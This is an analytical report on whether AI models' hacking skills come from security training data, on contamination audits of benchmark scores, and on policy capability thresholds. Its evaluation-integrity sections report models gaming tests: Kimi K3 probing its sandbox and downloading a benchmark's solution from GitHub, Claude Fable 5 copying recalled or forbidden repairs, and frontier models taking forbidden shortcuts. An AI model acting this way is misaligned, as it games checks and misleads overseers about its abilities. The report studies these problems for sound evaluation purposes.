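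Anthropic's team writes that it "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and attributes them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic's tests provide good evidence for one reading of this statement, that the model was not reciting known attacks, but very little for another, that it would have become just as good at hacking without any security data.

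### Flaws that nobody had reported

When Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a set of known flaws in the Linux kernel, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. The team therefore relied mainly on zero-days, flaws that nobody has reported. They gave the model a program's source code and a short request to find a vulnerability, but no internet access. A standard tool could automatically confirm most of these flaws.

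Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another that testers and reviewers had missed since 2010 in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. It also reported thousands of flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Security contractors checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating for 89 percent of them.

Carlini and colleagues argue that such discoveries must be genuine, because a description of an unknown flaw cannot have been in the training corpus. This is nearly right, since OpenBSD's developers would probably have fixed a serious flaw if someone had described it publicly. But the corpus could have contained a semantic duplicate, such as an explanation of the same mistake in a related program. Such duplicates might explain some of the discoveries, but hardly thousands of them across so many kinds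 of software. Anthropic could check individual cases by searching its corpus for reports of similar errors.

Evaluators can also use flaws that became public only after a model's training data ends. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 21 Windows kernel flaws from January and February 2026. The models received Microsoft's short description of each flaw and the program before and after the repair. These gave strong clues about where to look, so the test measured skill at exploiting flaws more than skill at finding them.

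| Model | Flaws used to crash Windows | Flaws used to take full control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |

The same pattern appeared with smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Only Mythos Preview exploited all 12.

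An old flaw can still provide evidence of generalization if the model's solution is new. Cheng and colleagues also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For one flaw, the public exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build the benchmark, had privately discussed the plan this exploit used with someone who had written an earlier one. They had dismissed the plan as too complex, and Lee knew of no public information about it.

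### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

These results show that Mythos Preview can generalize, but not which training data it generalized from. Carlini and colleagues credit language models' success partly to "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs". They add that Mythos Preview's exploits combined well-understood techniques, although the flaws and combinations were new. A model can learn about earlier bugs and standard techniques only from text or code about security, or from practice on security tasks. Without that training, Mythos Preview might never have found the OpenBSD flaw, even though no document described the flaw.

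Security material is also hard to avoid when collecting code. In *Feyospace-v1*, Zongjie Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to review 428,000 changes from the Linux kernel's history and identified 38,519 of them, or 9 percent, as meaningful security fixes. The count is rough because language models did much of the sorting, and the kernel probably attracts more security work than most software. Still, a developer who trains a model on the kernel's history to teach it ordinary programming also gives it tens of thousands of examples of flaws and their repairs.

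The word "explicitly" also allows for security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a developer might reward a model for finding and repairing flaws without asking it to attack anything. Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both repairing and exploiting flaws. To learn how much the skill depends on security data, Anthropic would have to train a comparable model without that data, and it has not published such a comparison for Mythos Preview.

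### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published a comparison of this kind in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports Moonshot's finding that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as the company increased post-training. The company traced the rise to security content in the general mid-training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning.

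Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it released, but kept general coding tasks. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would push the limits of AI hacking ability.

To measure the effect, Moonshot used its own test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defenses switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports scores on the same test of 33.3 percent for Kimi K3 and 85.7 percent for V4.1-Flash, a rival open model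 from DeepSeek.

Maier comments that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. But its reinforcement learning had included security tasks, and removing security data lowered its score. So a model can fit a description much like Anthropic's even when security data contributed to its skill.

### What the 9.5 points amount to

Without the removal, K3.1 Pro scored 57.2 points higher than K3. The removal took away about a sixth of that gain:

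(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 0.17.

But the failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19.0 percent. When a model already solves nearly every task, even a large loss of skill changes the score by only a few points. Allowing three attempts also hides some of the loss. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in three is 1 − (1 − p)³. The single-attempt success rates in the table come from this formula and are rough estimates, because real tasks differ in difficulty.

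| | Kimi K3 | K3.1 Pro without the removal | K3.1 Pro as released | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved within three attempts | 33.3% | 90.5% | 81.0% | 17% |
| Estimated success per attempt | 13% | 54% | 43% | 28% |

Chance may explain some or all of the difference. The four published scores match 7, 19, 17 and 18 tasks solved out of 21. A larger test could produce the same rounded percentages, but if there were only 21 tasks, the model solved just two fewer with the removal. Two versions of a model could easily differ by that much through luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the much larger rise from 7 tasks to 17 or 19.

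The comparison also leaves out pretraining, the stage where a model acquires most of its knowledge. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained K3, so both versions started from the same pretraining. Security text from that stage could have covered much of the same material as the later security data, in which case removing the later data would have little effect. The 9.5 points therefore measure only how much the later data added to the skill the model already had, and may greatly understate how much that skill depends on security data overall.

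This may be one reason the effect looks much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering from the start of pretraining removed 42 to 46 percent of the advantage over guessing on multiple-choice questions. Guessing would solve essentially none of Moonshot's tasks, so the equivalent figure for K3.1 Pro is 9.5 / 90.5, or about 10 percent. The subject may also matter, since Moonshot kept the general coding tasks, which exercise many of the skills hacking requires.

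An outside evaluation confirms that the released model is still a capable attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. No open-weight model had reached that level before. The comparison did not include the version trained with the security data, so it does not show what effect removing that data had.

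### Kimi K3 and the distillation explanation

Kimi K3 had seemed much weaker at hacking three months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together in July 2026. They switched off the safeguards on the American models they used for comparison. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report results from ExploitBench and from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

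| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| V8 flaws used to run the attacker's own code, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking before K3. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the two best American models.

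The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak exploit scores. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced help with cyberattacks, so anyone who collected Claude's answers would get plenty of ordinary programming but few exploits. A model trained mostly on such answers might do well on general tests and badly on exploits. If this happened, K3 would be a large-scale example of a model lacking a capability because the relevant training data was missing.

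A simpler explanation for the scores, however, is that a zero at this level was normal for any model somewhat behind the leader. When Cheng and colleagues ran ExploitBench in May, Mythos Preview used 21 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. No other model in the same setup did so with any of the flaws, including earlier versions of Claude, which were not limited to what Anthropic lets the public see. The UK institute estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking, and Mythos Preview was then about three months old.

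K3's results on easier security tasks fit both explanations. According to *Feyospace-v1*, K3 solved 82.9 percent of the tasks in CyberGym, a test in which a model must trigger known flaws in real software. Anthropic reported 83.1 percent for Mythos Preview, though with a different setup. K3's score may not be sound, since Constantin reports that K3 once escaped a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. If the score is sound, K3 was good at triggering known flaws but had trouble turning them into exploits. Distillation from a censored model could produce that pattern. But Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in older models. All the models they tested could trigger flaws in V8, while only the newer ones got any further.

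Moonshot later gave the same model more post-training without the security data, and its score on the in-house test rose from 33.3 to 81.0 percent. This also suggests that K3 lacked general post-training more than it lacked examples of exploits. The evidence is indirect, because Moonshot used a different test and the new training data could also have included text from other companies' models. Moonshot may well have distilled Claude, but K3's exploit scores are poor evidence for it. A better test would be whether K3 scored lower on exploits than other models with similar general ability whose developers had not distilled anyone's model.

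### Training directly on security tasks

Other researchers have added security data to open models instead of removing it. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) began with Qwen 3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They turned public records of vulnerabilities into tasks whose solutions a computer could check, and had another model, GLM 5.2, attempt them with a written guide to analyzing software. They then fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 on the successful attempts. Its score on CyberGym rose from 29.6 to 58.1 percent.

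Much of what Qwen 3.5 learned appears to have been a way of working. The guide recommended steps for exploring a program and for checking results. Qwen 3.5 almost never took these steps before training. Afterwards, without the guide, it took each kind slightly more than once per task on average. The trained model also did better than its teacher, GLM 5.2, which scored 43.3 percent without the guide. GLM 5.2 succeeded in 46.5 percent of attempts when it had the guide and five 15-minute attempts instead of one hour-long attempt.

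The model may have improved partly by recalling test items from its training data. Many of the training tasks came from public collections of flaws found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software, and CyberGym draws on the same service. The main text of *CyberFactory* does not mention removing test items from the training data. Yang and colleagues did not train a second copy of Qwen 3.5 on an equal amount of ordinary programming, so some of the gain could come from practice at long tasks of any kind.

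In *Feyospace-v1*, Li and colleagues tested a Qwen model and two models that other developers had made from it by further training aimed mainly at coding. The test used capture-the-flag problems, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden string. The original model solved 19.7 percent of them, one descendant solved 23.4 percent, and the other solved only 4.8 percent. Coding practice evidently does not always make a model better at hacking. However, the low score does not prove that the second descendant had lost knowledge, since training can also change how a model uses its tools or when it gives up.

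Li and colleagues then trained three Qwen models on about 164,000 worked examples, 83 percent of them on security or hardware and the rest on ordinary coding. All three improved on CyberGym, but none reached either of the top two levels of ExploitBench. In a separate experiment, the team trained a 125-billion-parameter model only on examples of exploits. The model went from achieving 13 percent of ExploitBench's intermediate goals to 19 percent, but it still couldn't take control of any program.

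### How the accounts fit together

The table compares the effects of security data across these experiments. The last column uses odds (tasks solved per task failed) because a change of a few points means more near the top of a scale than in the middle. Moonshot's figures come from its own test, and the others come from CyberGym.

| Model | Without the security data | With it | Odds multiplied by |
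|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 81.0% | 90.5% | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3.5, 397 billion parameters (*CyberFactory*) | 29.6% | 58.1% | 3.3 |
| Qwen 3.5, 122 billion (*Feyospace-v1*) | 29.1% | 50.1% | 2.4 |
| Qwen 3.6, 35 billion (*Feyospace-v1*) | 9.8% | 51.3% | 9.7 |
| Qwen 3.8, 27 billion (*Feyospace-v1*) | 54.5% | 63.2% | 1.4 |

Measured this way, the effect at Moonshot is no longer unusually small, but the rows are not fully comparable. The baseline Qwen models had no extra training, whereas both versions of K3.1 Pro had extensive training on other subjects. Only Moonshot's comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the security content, but it is also the one that may rest on only two tasks.

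Moonshot's results support an important part of Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, that general training can greatly improve a large model's hacking. K3.1 Pro gained 47.7 points over K3 even though Moonshot had removed the security data from its additional training. Differences in size and training may explain why the model in *Feyospace-v1* instead got worse after training on code. That model was about a hundredth of the size of K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot's reinforcement learning covered hundreds of subjects, not mainly coding.

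The larger disagreement is over how much security data matters. Anthropic's explanation mentions only general improvements, whereas Moonshot identified two sources of security data and *CyberFactory* nearly doubled a model's score by adding such data. These could all be true if general training mostly teaches a model to make better use of security knowledge it already has. In arithmetic experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, reinforcement learning extended a skill to much harder problems only if pretraining had included a small amount of the relevant material. Pretraining on public code would give any large model far more than a small amount of security material.

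If that is what happened, removing security data late in training will slow the growth of hacking skill but not prevent it. To prevent it, a developer would have to start removing the data in pretraining, which would probably also make the model worse at finding and repairing flaws. Nobody has published such an experiment on a model large enough to write exploits like those of Mythos Preview.

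## Checking whether dangerous-capability test scores reflect recall

Anthropic and Moonshot measured their models' hacking skill with test scores, but a score doesn't show whether a model worked out its answers, recalled them from its training data, or looked them up during the test.

Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, describes how the security company Endor Labs tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 200 tasks, each to repair a publicly known flaw in open-source software. The company compared the model's repairs with the official ones, examined its commands and reasoning, and had a language model review suspicious cases. It concluded that Fable 5 had cheated on 38 tasks. In 33 of them, the model had recalled the official repair from its training. In four, it had found a repaired copy of the code on the test machine, and in one it had taken the repair from the project's version history,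 which the instructions prohibited.

Evidence of recall came from details in Fable 5's repairs that it could not have found in the task. One repair included the flaw's official identification number, which appeared in neither the task description nor the code. In another, 34 lines matched the official repair character for character, including an idiosyncratic comment. Fable 5 also solved four tasks that no earlier model had solved. Its repairs for two of them resembled the official ones, but Endor Labs judged them probably genuine because the code differed in small ways and the model's reasoning showed how it had derived them.

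A search for matching text can miss less literal recall. Compagna's *Best in Class, Novel in Method*, which covers Endor Labs' test of Claude Opus 5, again reported 38 cases of cheating, most of them recall. Some followed a new pattern called "recall-then-diverge". The name suggests that the model starts from a remembered repair and then departs from it, which would leave less matching text to find.

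### Looking up the answer during the test

In August 2026 the research company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had looked up the solution to a hacking task. The company had built its test with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. Paganini (2026) explains in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* that the test environment blocked most of the internet but allowed a few sites for maintaining software, including GitHub, which hosts the benchmark's official files. K3 checked which sites it could reach, downloaded the benchmark and read the solution.

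Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, acknowledged the leak in the test environment but faulted K3 for using it. He said this suggested that K3 lacked internal guardrails, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. The Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026) that the UK institute blamed improper settings and that Moonshot declined to comment. Whoever was at fault, K3 had not solved the task itself, so counting its answer as correct would overstate its hacking skill.

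Other models have done the same. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, searched the records of its past evaluations for cheating, as Hamin and Edelman describe in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. CAISI found that on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet in three cases and o3 had in one.

The UK institute reported higher rates in July 2026, but it counted more kinds of behavior. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. The institute's definition, which CyberScoop quotes, covers any out-of-scope or forbidden shortcut, including attacks on unrelated systems. The share of tests in which models looked up answers can therefore be no higher than these figures.

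Evaluators can usually detect when a model looks up an answer by checking its commands and network traffic. Recall is harder to detect because it leaves no such record.

### How much recall can raise a score

Suppose a share f of a test's items is contaminated, meaning that the training corpus contained the questions or answers. If the model's success rate is c on those items and s on the clean ones, then

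observed score = f × c + (1 − f) × s.

For example, if 20 percent of the items are contaminated, and the model solves 95 percent of those and 60 percent of the whole test, its success rate on clean items is

s = (0.60 − 0.20 × 0.95) / 0.80 ≈ 0.51.

Contamination has raised the score by about 9 points. This estimate depends heavily on f, as the table shows for the same observed score of 60 percent.

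| Share of items contaminated | Success rate on clean items |
|---|---|
| 5% | 58% |
| 20% | 51% |
| 40% | 37% |
| 60% | 8% |

An investigator who counts only word-for-word copies may therefore greatly overestimate a model's skill, since a corpus can contain many more paraphrases.

Contamination adds f × (c − s), the difference between the observed score and s. The same contaminated items therefore raise a weak model's score more than a strong model's. If a model solves 90 percent of the clean items, then with f = 0.20 and c = 0.95, contamination adds only 1 percentage point.

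The calculation assumes that the clean and contaminated items are equally difficult. If the contaminated items are mostly well-known, easy problems, the model might have solved many of them without having seen them in training, and its success rate on the clean items will understate its skill on the test as a whole.

### The memorization audit of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, includes a detailed check for recall. The check covers three versions of SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real problems in open-source software. The official solutions are public, so they can easily end up in a training corpus. Anthropic had tried to remove them but still saw signs of memorization. In one case, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then reproduced exact parts of the official one.

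The audit had four steps:

1. A Claude model compared each solution with the official one and estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model under test had memorized it. It looked for identical code where other approaches were possible and for distinctive comments. Its instructions were to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce.
2. A separate program flagged solutions that shared substantial comments with the official ones.
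3. Anthropic removed every problem on which any attempt by any of the models looked too suspicious, then recalculated all the scores.
4. It repeated the calculation with cutoffs for the estimated probability across the whole range from 0 to 1.

A cutoff of 0.7 removed 8 to 15 percent of the problems in each version. The table gives the scores before any removal.

| Version | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Lead in points |
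|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 |

At the 0.7 cutoff, the lead shrank by at most 3.5 points on any version. Mythos Preview stayed well ahead at every cutoff, although the scores became erratic when fewer than about 30 problems remained. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement. It also noted that as the cutoff rose and more suspicious problems returned to the test, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. This is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some hard problems that the older models couldn't solve.

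Anthropic used other checks for tests that were not about software. Most of the questions and answers in CharXiv, a test about charts from scientific papers, were in the training corpus. Anthropic rewrote 100 items by hand to change the answers, for example by asking about the second-lowest line in a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two rival models scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals. Anthropic dropped MMMU-Pro, a test with many images from exams and textbooks, because a large fraction of the images were in the training data and few of the questions were easy to rewrite.

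On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information online, Mythos Preview scored 86.9 percent. Without web access or extended reasoning, it still scored 24.0 percent. Some of those responses contained long deductions, so Anthropic considers the 15.1 percent success rate among short responses a better upper limit on memorization. If the model had memorized 15.1 percent of the answers and got all of them right, its success rate on the rest would be

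(86.9 − 15.1) / (100 − 15.1) ≈ 85 percent.

Memorization on that scale would have added only about 2 points to the score.

### Criticism of the SWE-bench audit

The main objection is that an unreliable auditor can make memorization look like skill. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post written about a month after the model was announced, reports that K. Matthew Dupree demonstrated this with a simulation. The post adds several objections of its own.

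If two models solve the same 60 of 100 problems through skill, and the newer one solves another 20 from memory, its 20-point lead is due entirely to memorization. If the auditor catches half of the memorized solutions and removes those problems, the newer model has solved 70 of the remaining 90 and the older one 60, so the newer model still leads by about 11 percentage points. A stricter cutoff won't help if the auditor considers the other ten memorized solutions no more suspicious than ordinary ones.

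Anthropic's figures limit how much of Mythos Preview's lead memorization could explain. On SWE-bench Verified, the lead was still at least 9.6 points at the 0.7 cutoff. For memorization to explain the whole lead, the auditor would have had to miss nearly two-thirds of the memorized solutions that produced it. That is possible, and Anthropic gives no error rate for the auditor. The company could measure one by training a model on some of the official solutions and counting how many of its copied answers the auditor flags.

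A further objection applies only to SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 of its 500 problems and found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4 percent). Some of the automatic tests require a function name that the task description never mentions. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6 percent. Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent, so it must have solved at least 51 of the flawed problems. A model that knows a project's conventions might guess some of the missing details, but recall is a likely explanation for many of these successes.

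The blog post also questions the audit's results for SWE-bench Pro. The benchmark's creators chose code with licenses that make it less likely to appear in training data, and OpenAI had found less contamination in Pro than in SWE-bench Verified. But the blogger read Anthropic's chart as showing a median estimated probability of memorization of 42 percent for Pro and 35 percent for Verified. Either Mythos Preview's training data contained many solutions to Pro, or the auditor's estimates are unreliable. The chart also implies a score of 84.8 percent on Pro, compared with 77.8 percent in the card's main table.

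Anthropic's conclusion is therefore too strong for SWE-bench Verified, where recall may account for much of the lead, and the audit alone does not establish it for the other two versions. But there is better evidence that Mythos Preview's overall improvement is real. It scored 97.6 percent on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after its training data ended, while Opus 4.6 scored 42.3 percent. Two of the three AI judges were Anthropic's own models, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no faults in 58 of the 60 solutions. In software, the evidence includes the gains Anthropic reports on internal tests that were in no training corpus, and the model's discovery of previously unknown flaws.

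The blogger suggests a more direct test: having the model explain a solution from the problem description, without seeing the code. A detailed and correct explanation would be good evidence of recall. Failure would be weaker evidence against it, since a model may recognize a solution only when it sees the surrounding code.

### What changed in later system cards

When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 later in April, it wrote that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held without the problems that showed signs of memorization. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro scores* points out that Anthropic published neither the list of flagged problems nor the score without them, so outsiders could not check the claim.

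Three later Anthropic cards, from June, July and September 2026, have no separate section on contamination. The June card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, refers readers to the April audit, although that audit examined earlier models. The June card also describes SWE-bench Pro as having "reduced" public leakage of solutions, whereas the April card described it as having none.

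Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists websites that the model could not use during two tests, which guards against looking up answers but not against recalling them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) no longer reports SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic also added newer tests, including, for Opus 5, the July 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, held after that model's May knowledge cutoff. Replacing old tests is a reasonable response to contamination, but scores on the remaining public tests still need checking.

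### Private, recent and rewritten tests

A private test avoids the problem as long as its questions stay secret. If it has a public counterpart of similar difficulty, comparing scores on the two also shows how much publication has inflated the public scores. In a test of legal work reported in Anthropic's June card, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9.6 percent on the public tasks and 10.4 percent on tasks that the legal AI company Harvey had withheld, so there is no sign that contamination helped it.

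However, private tests are often small. RiemannBench, a private mathematics test in the same card, has 25 problems. Mythos 5 scored 12 points higher on it than Mythos Preview, a difference of only three problems. Outsiders also cannot check the quality of private questions. And a model can still train on similar public questions, which can raise its score on the private ones, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with murder mysteries.

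Recent tasks are easier for outsiders to check. ArXivMath takes new problems each month from recent research papers. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used the 71 problems from March and April 2026 to avoid overlap with the training data, and the model scored 78.5 percent. These problems soon become unsuitable for testing newer models, so people have to keep writing new ones.

Using recent tasks also does not stop models from looking up solutions. AI Productivity describes a hacking test in which one model recited known methods for breaking into practice machines. The testers switched to newer machines, but after about an hour GPT-5.3 Codex searched the internet for other people's solutions. Evaluators who use recent public tasks therefore need to block internet access or check what the model looked up.

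Rewriting old questions lets evaluators keep using a test whose originals have leaked, but the new questions must be as difficult as the old ones. All three models did better on Anthropic's rewritten CharXiv questions, which may mean that the rewriting made them slightly easier. If so, the difference in difficulty could have hidden an advantage from memorizing the originals. Giving both versions to a model that had never trained on the originals would show whether their difficulty differs.

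### Checks on biology and hacking tests

Anthropic's April audit covered programming and questions about images, not dangerous capabilities. Neither the April card nor the three later ones has a section on contamination in its biology or hacking tests. This is a notable gap, especially for tests such as ExploitBench that use publicly known flaws.

For hacking, evaluators can limit recall by testing models on unreported or newly published security flaws, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models on private cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. According to *How good is Mythos?*, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of an attack on one of these ranges in three of ten attempts, while Opus 4.6 reached 28 steps in its best attempt. Neither model could have memorized a private network, although both could have learned the general techniques from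 public sources.

Published checks are rarer for biology. O'Brien and colleagues separated out the WMDP questions that a model could guess from the answers alone, which removes test-taking shortcuts but not recall. Anthropic's evaluations also include work by outside experts and trials of how much a model helps people with biological tasks. A memorized answer key is less useful in these trials than in a multiple-choice test, but the trials are slow and expensive, and a model may still help by reciting published material.

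### When recall is itself the danger

Recall makes a model look more capable than it is on an ordinary benchmark, but in a test of dangerous capabilities, the recalled text may itself be harmful. A model that can recite and explain instructions for a known weapon could help someone who would not have found or understood them alone, even if the model could not solve any new problem.

How much recall matters can depend on the risk being tested, as Anthropic's two categories of chemical and biological risk show. CB-1 covers significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make and use existing kinds of weapons. For this danger, it may not matter whether the model remembers the instructions or works them out, so evaluators who discard every recalled answer may underestimate it. CB-2 covers new kinds of weapons, and a model reaches it if it can replace the rare experts whom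 even a well-resourced team would need. Reciting an old solution is poor evidence of that ability, so evaluators may overestimate the danger from new weapons if they count every recalled answer as skill.

The same applies to hacking. A memorized exploit can work against unpatched computers, but reproducing one does not show that the model could find or exploit an unknown flaw. Copying a benchmark's solution file, as K3 did, shows even less about hacking skill, because real targets do not come with one.

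Evaluators can investigate both dangers by rewriting a test in two ways. First, they can keep the facts and change the wording and order of the answers. If the score falls sharply, the model had probably memorized the test questions and couldn't reliably use the underlying knowledge. If the score stays high, the model has usable knowledge, wherever it came from. Second, evaluators can change the problem so that the old answer no longer works. A model that does well on the original version but badly on this one may still be dangerous in the hands of people who need existing instructions, but its high score on the original is weak evidence that it could solve a new problem.

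## What tracing can contribute to policy thresholds

A company that finds a dangerous capability has to decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which it needs stronger safeguards. Under the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that decision does not depend on where the capability came from. The origin matters more for later decisions, such as whether to filter the next model's training data or withhold this model's weights.

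### Thresholds in company frameworks

AI companies set most thresholds themselves. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most risk management is still voluntary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all define their thresholds by what a model can do or help people do. The table shows some of these thresholds for biological and chemical weapons.

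| Company and threat | Ability at the threshold | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, existing kinds of weapon | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use a weapon | None stated |
| Anthropic, new kinds of weapon | Replaces one of a small number of world-leading specialists | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, known threats | Gives novices meaningful help in creating one | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
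| Google, all threats of this type | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | A world without generative AI |

OpenAI calls the help in its definition "counterfactual assistance", meaning the difference between what a novice can do with the model and with the tools of 2021. Controlled pretraining experiments measure a different counterfactual, the effect of training data. A model could reach OpenAI's threshold purely by reciting documents, as long as novices could not have got the same help from the 2021 tools.

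Some thresholds exclude simple recall because they require something new. OpenAI's highest level for hacking, called Critical, includes models that can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach this level, and described this classification in terms of what the model could do.

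Two provisions come closer to the question of origin. Google considers a model's "provenance", along with its size and test scores, when it decides whether a new version has changed enough to need another full assessment. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can depend on whether automation, rather than more staff or computing power, plausibly explains much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Like tracing, this requires a causal judgment, but about the company's research rather than its training data.

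These policies change often. Anthropic's policy is in its ninth version since September 2023. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI decided in August to replace a framework that no longer fit the systems it was building.

### Thresholds in law

In the European Union, companies can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it define tiers of risk mainly by a model's capabilities, then decide for themselves whether the risk is acceptable. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, they use training data analysis, among other sources, to assess a risk. If they find the risk unacceptable, they can filter and clean the training data to reduce it, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes.

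Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This helps explain why the laws, like the frameworks, focus on capabilities.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk makes an exception for information from a model if the same information is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than an AI model. If a corpus search finds a hazardous answer on a public web page, the developer has evidence that the exception applies. If the model instead pieced the answer together from scattered clues, as GPT-3.5 did with the hidden cities, there may be no public source that states it. Whether the model recalled the answer or generalized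 to it could therefore affect the developer's legal position, although the exception depends on public access and not on what the model trained on.

SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the EU's strictest rules also use a compute threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, notes that the company's Preparedness Framework does not depend on such thresholds. Training compute is easy to count, but it does not show what the training data contains.

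### Rules that act on the data

The US government briefly had a reporting threshold that depended on the kind of data. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

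The lower limit would have covered the largest version of Evo 2, the genome model, which appeared a month later. It has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴.

A rule like this is crude but simple to apply, because a developer knows roughly what its corpus contains and does not have to trace any capability. Evo 2 would not have been exempt, even though its developers had left out the viruses that infect humans. A general language model trained on thousands of virology papers would have been subject to the higher limit, because the papers would be a tiny share of its corpus.

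A proposal published in *Science* in 2026 would instead control access to the data. It would sort biological data into graded levels, leaving most of it open and restricting the small part most likely to give a model hazardous abilities. The protein experiments by Maiwald and colleagues suggest that such data matter, but also that restrictions would achieve little where the data are already public. Restrictions would do more good for hazardous data that laboratories have not yet published.

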